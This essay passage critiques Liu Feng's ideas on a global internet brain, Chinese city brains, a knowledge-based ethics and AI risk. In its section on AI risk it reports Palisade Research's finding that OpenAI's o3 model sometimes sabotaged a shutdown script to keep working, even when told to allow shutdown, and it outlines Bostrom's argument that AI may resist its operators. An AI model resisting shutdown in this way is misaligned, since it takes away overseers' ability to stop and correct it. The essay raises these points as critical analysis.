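Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, rejects the idea that AI is advancing along a single path from narrow systems to general intelligence and then superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (roughly "Reflections on the continuity theory of AI, and an ontological inquiry"), he compares its development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split apart. He describes a technical break, when AI turns from a tool into an agent; a philosophical one, when it becomes a knower whose experience does not come from a human body; and finally an ontological one, when the conditions of human existence change.

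Yang criticizes a general view of which Liu's seven grades are a clear example. The weighted score is most open to this criticism, because a change from tool to agent would add just a few points to it. Liu's scheme does have one sharp break, between grades four and five, where the ability to create first appears.

Yang also challenges Liu and Shi's belief that AI remains a tool. One of his examples is RT-2, a DeepMind model for controlling robots, which could identify an object that might serve as an improvised hammer. He sees this as a degree of agency, but the example is weak evidence for that, and Yang himself calls his essay philosophical speculation about future possibilities. He agrees with Liu that superintelligence may take a collective form, but his collective consists of AI agents and needs no human members.

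The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) is closer to Liu on this point. In lectures at the University of Lisbon, she argued that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She also thinks separate companies' AI services may organize themselves into opaque "megasystems", which in Liu's terms would be a left brain that nobody had designed as a whole.

### Does intelligence add up?

Liu's formula adds human, machine and cloud intelligence together. Taken literally, it means that adding a capable machine to a group can never make the group less intelligent, and that how the members work together makes no difference.

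A group can do better than any of its members. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) cites many such cases and treats them as an emergent result of the members' joint effort. Malone reports that a group's collective intelligence is correlated with its members' social intelligence, which researchers measure by asking people to judge what someone is feeling from a picture of the eyes. In the original experiments, which Anita Williams Woolley, Malone and colleagues published in 2010, the members' average intelligence only weakly predicted how well a group did. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that individual IQ explained most of the differences between groups. If they are right, the intelligence of a small group is closer to the sum of its members' intelligence than Malone's work suggests.

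It is a poor approximation for people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the person was the stronger partner and to hurt when the AI was. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and AI is now the stronger partner in many more tasks, so adding a person may lower the result more often.

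Adding people can also cause problems. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It could easily affect Liu's cloud reflex arcs, where a person who notices smoke may assume that somebody else has already pressed the alarm. Putting one person in charge of the alarm might solve the problem without adding intelligence to the group, but Liu's formula has no term for organization.

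## Liu's forecasts, his ethics and the question of control

Liu expected the people and machines on the internet to combine into one intelligence within a few years. He made his main forecasts in papers and essays from 2017 to 2019, and only two of those forecasts have dates that have passed.

| Forecast | Source | Liu's date | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every building, car, shop and appliance will have an account in Big SNS | *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City*, 2017 | None | Yes, but it has no deadline |
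| AI will either overtake human intelligence or approach it without passing it | Liu and colleagues, 2017 | None | Only if AI overtakes |
| Human groups and internet AI will merge as two hemispheres | Liu's smart-society essay, about 2018 | After 2020 | Partly |
| Knowledge will grow toward omniscience | Liu and Shi, 2018 | As time approaches infinity | No |
| Company "brains" will converge | 21CTO, 2019 | 2019 | Yes |
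| The number of linked people, devices and natural things will grow exponentially | 21CTO, 2019 | None | Yes |
| The superintelligence will keep getting more intelligent | 21CTO, 2019 | None | Only with an agreed measure |
| The network will spread beyond Earth and finally across the cosmos | 21CTO, 2019 | None | Only its early steps |

### How the forecasts have fared

The company brains did not converge. Four of the eight companies on 21CTO's list (Tencent, Baidu, iFlytek and Qihoo) helped to draft a technical standard for city brains, *Basic regulations for digital neurons in City Brain* (2022), which the Chinese Institute of Command and Control published. Liu's name comes first in its list of drafters. But drafting a standard together does not join the companies' systems, and Alibaba, Huawei, Didi and Google are not among the participants. Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, but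 Google already owned DeepMind.

The forecast about two hemispheres has proved more accurate, though Liu never described what a completed merger would look like. More than a billion people now use AI, and what they write online helps to train later systems, so people and machines contribute to each other's work far more than they did in 2018. But most of this use consists of one person asking one company's system for help, whereas Liu's right hemisphere was supposed to be the collective intelligence of social networks.

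Big SNS has not appeared. The nearest thing in the home is probably Matter, a standard that lets one company's lamp or lock work with another company's app. Apple, Google, Amazon, Samsung and others released it in 2022. A lamp that uses Matter still has no account of its own and can't message a passing ambulance.

The two curves of 2017 are harder to judge. The repeated tests that Liu and colleagues proposed could disprove the curve on which AI never overtakes people, but they could never confirm it, because AI might still overtake people later. AI has now proved theorems that the best human specialists had failed to prove for decades, so that curve is already wrong for mathematics. Whether it is wrong for intelligence as a whole depends on how much weight one gives to the ability to judge what is worth doing, which Liu thinks machines lack.

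The network has grown from about 4.1 billion people online in 2019 to about 6 billion in 2025, according to International Telecommunication Union estimates. The number of users can't keep growing exponentially for long, because there are only about 8 billion people. The problem with the cosmic forecast is signal delay. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, so a sensor there that needed an answer from a data center on Earth would wait more than eight years.

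### City brains in 2026

Liu's ideas have had their most practical test in cities, although it is hard to say how much of that work comes from him. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report for the UN's human settlements agency, gives a different origin for the city brain. Its lead author, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and helped to launch the City Brain project in Hangzhou in 2016, and he says that project introduced the concept. Wang wants cities to use fewer resources, a goal that doesn't require the internet to resemble a brain. He believes a city could eventually run on a tenth of what it uses today.

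The UN report's examples include a single parking platform for Hangzhou, a drone dispatch system in Guangzhou and traffic management around a large hospital in Chengdu. City offices and companies supplied many of these cases, and Wang had been promoting the idea for nine years, so the examples are better evidence of what cities are trying than of how well these projects work.

Hangzhou's street inspections are quite close to one of Liu's cloud reflex arcs. Ren and Ge (2026), in *从“日行数万步”到机器人巡查* ("From tens of thousands of steps a day to robot patrols"), report that inspectors used to walk the streets looking for broken paving, displaced manhole covers and dumped rubbish. Now camera vehicles, drones, fixed cameras and robots share the job, and buses and taxis also act as moving sensors. Their findings become work orders on one city platform. Different suppliers cover different areas, but everything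 passes through that platform, whereas in Big SNS any device could contact any other.

The consultancy Roland Berger describes a similar sequence in Huxiu's *AI城市治理加速从被动响应向主动治理转型* (2026) ("AI city governance moves faster from passive response to active governance"). Data reach the person who needs them, a model assesses the situation, an AI agent acts, and the system reports the result. Roland Berger estimates that about 80% of the resources and results are in traffic, public safety and law enforcement, and municipal services, where data are plentiful and the rules are clear. Education and medical care are still at the trial stage. It credits Hangzhou's system with reducing rush-hour congestion by nearly 15%, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how traffic changed in similar cities. It also reports that data standards differ and updates arrive late, much the same problem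 Liu called "information islands" in 2017.

On December 2, 2026, nine national ministries and agencies published a plan to greatly expand the use of AI in city governance, according to Xinhua (2026), in *我国将实施“人工智能+城市治理”行动* ("China to carry out an 'AI + city governance' campaign"). They want a group of capable "city governance agents" by 2030, as well as pilot cities and a network to monitor cities' "vital signs". They also want the models to be 自主可控, a policy term that roughly means independent and under domestic control. This requirement is in tension with Liu's standard, whose final aim is for any two neurons in the world to be able to communicate.

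Liu's way of measuring progress also favors a worldwide system. In *An age assessment model for maturity of city brain development maturity* (2022), Liu Feng and Liu Ying give each city brain an age based mainly on how large an area its planners cover.

| Area under one plan | Age of the brain |
|---|---|
| District or county | 0–5 |
| City | 6–11 |
| Province | 12–17 |
| Country | 18–23 |
| World | 24–29 |

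Quality then determines a system's age within its band. Liu and Liu Ying assess how well the system solves problems, its neurons and reflex arcs, its value for money, its safety, and how well it works as a whole. Including problem-solving and cost fixes a weakness of City IQ, which measured connection and speed. But Liu deliberately left size out of City IQ in 2017, and here size matters most, so even the best city brain could be rated no older than 11, while a badly run national one would start at 18.

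### The Omega point and the population knowledge base

Liu takes the final stage of this growth from Teilhard, known in Chinese as 德日进 (De Rijin). According to 21CTO's summary, Teilhard proposed a name for an internet-based superintelligence, but he could not have done so because he died in 1955, before the internet existed.

Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, counts Teilhard among several forerunners of the idea, including Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who compared society to a living body. Teilhard believed that evolution had produced life and then thought, and that human minds were now drawing together. At the Omega point they would unite with one another and with God through love, while remaining separate persons. Liu and Shi keep the endpoint but describe it as omniscience and omnipotence, with no role for love.

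In their 2018 ethics paper, Liu and Shi measure progress toward this point by the "population knowledge base", their term for everything a species holds in its genes, science and technology:

PKB(t) = Gene(t) + Sci(t) + Tech(t)

Gene(t) is the population's genetic information at time t, Sci(t) is the natural phenomena and laws the population has discovered, and Tech(t) is its technical ability to change nature. Liu and Shi think that species compete by enlarging their knowledge bases, and that humans dominate the Earth because theirs is growing ever faster. They turn this into an ethical rule that conduct is good if it promotes or protects the growth of the knowledge base, and bad if it hinders or harms that growth.

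The three terms have no common unit, so no one can use the formula to calculate how much new science would make up for a loss of genetic diversity. The formula also leaves out much of what people know, such as history, law and ethics, because these are neither laws of nature nor techniques for changing nature. Work in these fields, including Liu and Shi's paper on ethics, would therefore add little or nothing to the base.

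Endless growth does not guarantee omniscience either. A quantity can rise forever and stay below a fixed limit. Even unlimited growth can leave gaps, just as someone who listed even numbers forever would never list an odd one.

### Can evolution show what is right?

Liu and Shi begin their case that evolution has a direction by citing the neuroscientist John Eccles for the idea that the human brain contains the brains of fish, reptiles and earlier mammals, one wrapped around another. Comparative neuroscientists have largely given up this picture, because fish, reptiles and mammals all have versions of the same main brain parts. Evolution also doesn't always favor bigger brains. A young sea squirt swims using a simple brain, then settles on a rock and breaks most of it down. Liu and Shi also write that the knowledge bases of organisms other than humans have not changed for thousands of years,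 but bacteria can evolve resistance to a new antibiotic within a few years.

Even if evolution did favor knowledge, it wouldn't follow that people ought to promote it. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that premises about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be. Evolution has also produced parasites and infanticide, and few people would take these as moral guidance. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei similarly argue in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* that people should not do everything science makes possible. They want AI policy to ensure that people still have a use and that technical gaps do not make society less fair, and neither aim follows from the growth of knowledge.

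Liu and Shi could give a better defense by arguing that promoting knowledge usually does a lot of good, since knowledge helps cure diseases and feed people. But that defense makes human welfare the standard and knowledge a means to it. The choice of standard matters when knowledge and welfare conflict, as when a discovery makes it easier to build a biological weapon.

### Whom to save

Liu and Shi apply their rule to the trolley problem, in which a switchman must send a train that can't stop toward either five people or one. They would first ask which group will contribute more to humanity's future knowledge and wisdom. If nobody can tell and there is no third option, they would reluctantly save the five.

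The number of people therefore matters only because five strangers will probably contribute more than one. If the switchman expected the person alone on the track to contribute more than the other five together, under the rule he should let the five die. Liu and Shi accept a similar conclusion about the disaster film *2012*, in which the US president stays behind and lets a scientist escape. They agree with the president that a scientist is worth dozens of officials.

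A switchman would be bad at making this judgment. Gregor Mendel twice failed the exam to qualify as a teacher, and other scientists paid little attention to his work on heredity until 16 years after his death. In 1870, hardly anyone would have chosen to save him for the sake of biology.

The rule has a harder consequence for people who add little knowledge, such as someone with advanced dementia. Their genes count toward the knowledge base, but a laboratory could preserve that information by sequencing their DNA. Liu and Shi confine such choices to emergencies. They write that the group should not override individual interests in the vast majority of cases, because people who are free to explore add to the knowledge base. This reasoning gives a person with dementia little protection, since it depends on what the person might discover. If Liu and Shi think such people deserve protection anyway,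 they need a second principle that doesn't depend on the knowledge base.

Their paper ends by asking how to avoid the mistakes of social Darwinism, whose supporters used "survival of the fittest" to justify neglecting or harming people they considered unfit. It leaves the question to future research. This is a serious gap, because their theory ranks populations by knowledge and describes them as competitors. The theory compares species, but someone could apply the same formula to nations or classes.

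Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", had at least part of an answer. He argued that society exists for its members' benefit because they can feel and society as a whole cannot. Liu could adopt this argument, since he doesn't think that linking people and machines makes a network conscious. The bioethicist 劉善雅 offers another starting point, "contributive justice", in *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？* ("Can humanity escape an existential crisis?", 2025). On this view everyone has a duty to take part in society and should be able to do so without losing freedom or dignity. Cleaners and carers can meet that standard even if their work produces no discoveries.

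The rule is also hard to reconcile with Liu and Shi's views on machines. They discuss a video in which a man at Boston Dynamics pushed over a robot that was carrying boxes, and viewers protested that he had violated its rights. Liu and Shi reply that a tool without human creativity does not have the rights of a living person. But many people never create knowledge in Liu and Shi's strict sense, and they still have human rights. And if contribution to knowledge is what counts, a tool could take priority over a person. If a computer with the only copy of an important body of research were on one track and a stranger on the other, the switchman might have to save the computer under the rule.

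### Liu on the risks of AI

At the public discussion in 2018, Liu dismissed some fears of AI on the grounds that nobody knew how to build a conscious machine. He likened them to the fear in a Chinese idiom about a man who worried that the sky would fall. Someone asked whether two robots that talked to each other might keep getting smarter until they became conscious. Liu replied that the programmers and scientists who had designed the robots' programs would still be in control, because the robots could do nothing without those programs.

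A machine can do harm without being conscious. The makers of a learning program also have only limited control over what it learns. AlphaGo Zero's developers wrote its algorithm but could not have predicted its moves.

Liu had been more open to the danger a year earlier. In 2017 he and his colleagues treated the threat from AI as controversial and hoped their IQ test would help settle the question. But the risk also depends on what a system controls, and a simple program that operates a city's floodgates could do more damage than a highly intelligent one that can only play Go.

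Other Chinese scholars take the larger danger more seriously. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"), warns that AI might develop into a superintelligence that could dominate, enslave or even destroy people, although he is hopeful that humanity can keep developing too. According to 劉善雅, more than 850 public figures and experts called for a halt to work on superintelligence in October 2025. People who fear superintelligence argue that AI can improve itself and may outgrow human safeguards.

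In Bostrom's version of this argument, a capable AI might resist its operators simply to finish its task, even without feelings or a grudge, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gains more resources. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to keep solving mathematics problems. In some runs it did so even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The test was small and artificial, but it is direct evidence against assuming that a machine will obey because people wrote its program.

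### Human control of each neuron

In 2017, Liu listed permissions among the problems to solve before anyone could build Big SNS. For city brains, Liu, Shi and Zhong (2020) proposed in *城市大脑的定义与建设规范探讨* ("On the definition and construction norms of the city brain") that both people and AI should be able to control each neuron, with people having the greatest control.

The 2022 standard turns this into detailed rules. A neuron can represent a person, an object, a program or an organization. Its AI can answer messages, accept or refuse links with other neurons, and rearrange the chain of control. A human administrator can switch off any of these functions, and each neuron must have one human administrator with the highest authority over it. If human and AI commands conflict, the human command takes priority unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

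This position is much more useful than telling people not to worry. It makes someone responsible for every neuron, which could reduce the diffusion of responsibility. But authority over the parts doesn't guarantee control of the whole. In a long reflex arc, each administrator might approve a sensible step, yet the steps together might produce a bad result. An administrator responsible for thousands of street lamps might also have no time to overrule anything.

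The standard is less clear about which people are in control. It allows one neuron to control another completely, so that the controlled neuron can't leave without the controller's consent. It doesn't require a person to administer the neuron that represents them. Someone who controls a person's digital record could determine what others know about that person and which requests reach them, although this isn't the same as controlling the person.

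Liu's smart-society essay had raised some of these issues. It lists who should own and control the central nervous system as a research question, and also asks about the privacy and security of sensor data, the loss of jobs to machines and the safety of connected devices. The standard begins to address privacy by letting administrators choose what a neuron discloses and requiring security measures for sensitive devices, but it does not settle who should own the cloud. Yuan Wei would put this question first. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan argues that AI's benefits and risks come from how people use it, which depends on how society organizes production. If so, "human control" could mean control by whichever company or government owns the data centers.

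People might also give control to AI, and how much this matters depends on what they hand over. Passengers in a self-driving car still choose where it goes, but an AI that governed a society would make decisions for everyone in it.

Liu's standard doesn't draw this distinction, since the same rule covers a street lamp and an entire organization. Roland Berger comes closer in its advice to cities, which recommends giving AI less freedom in more dangerous uses and having people make the final decision in high-risk cases. The standard's exception for agreements is a weakness because it lets people agree to put AI commands above their own, without limiting which decisions they can give up.
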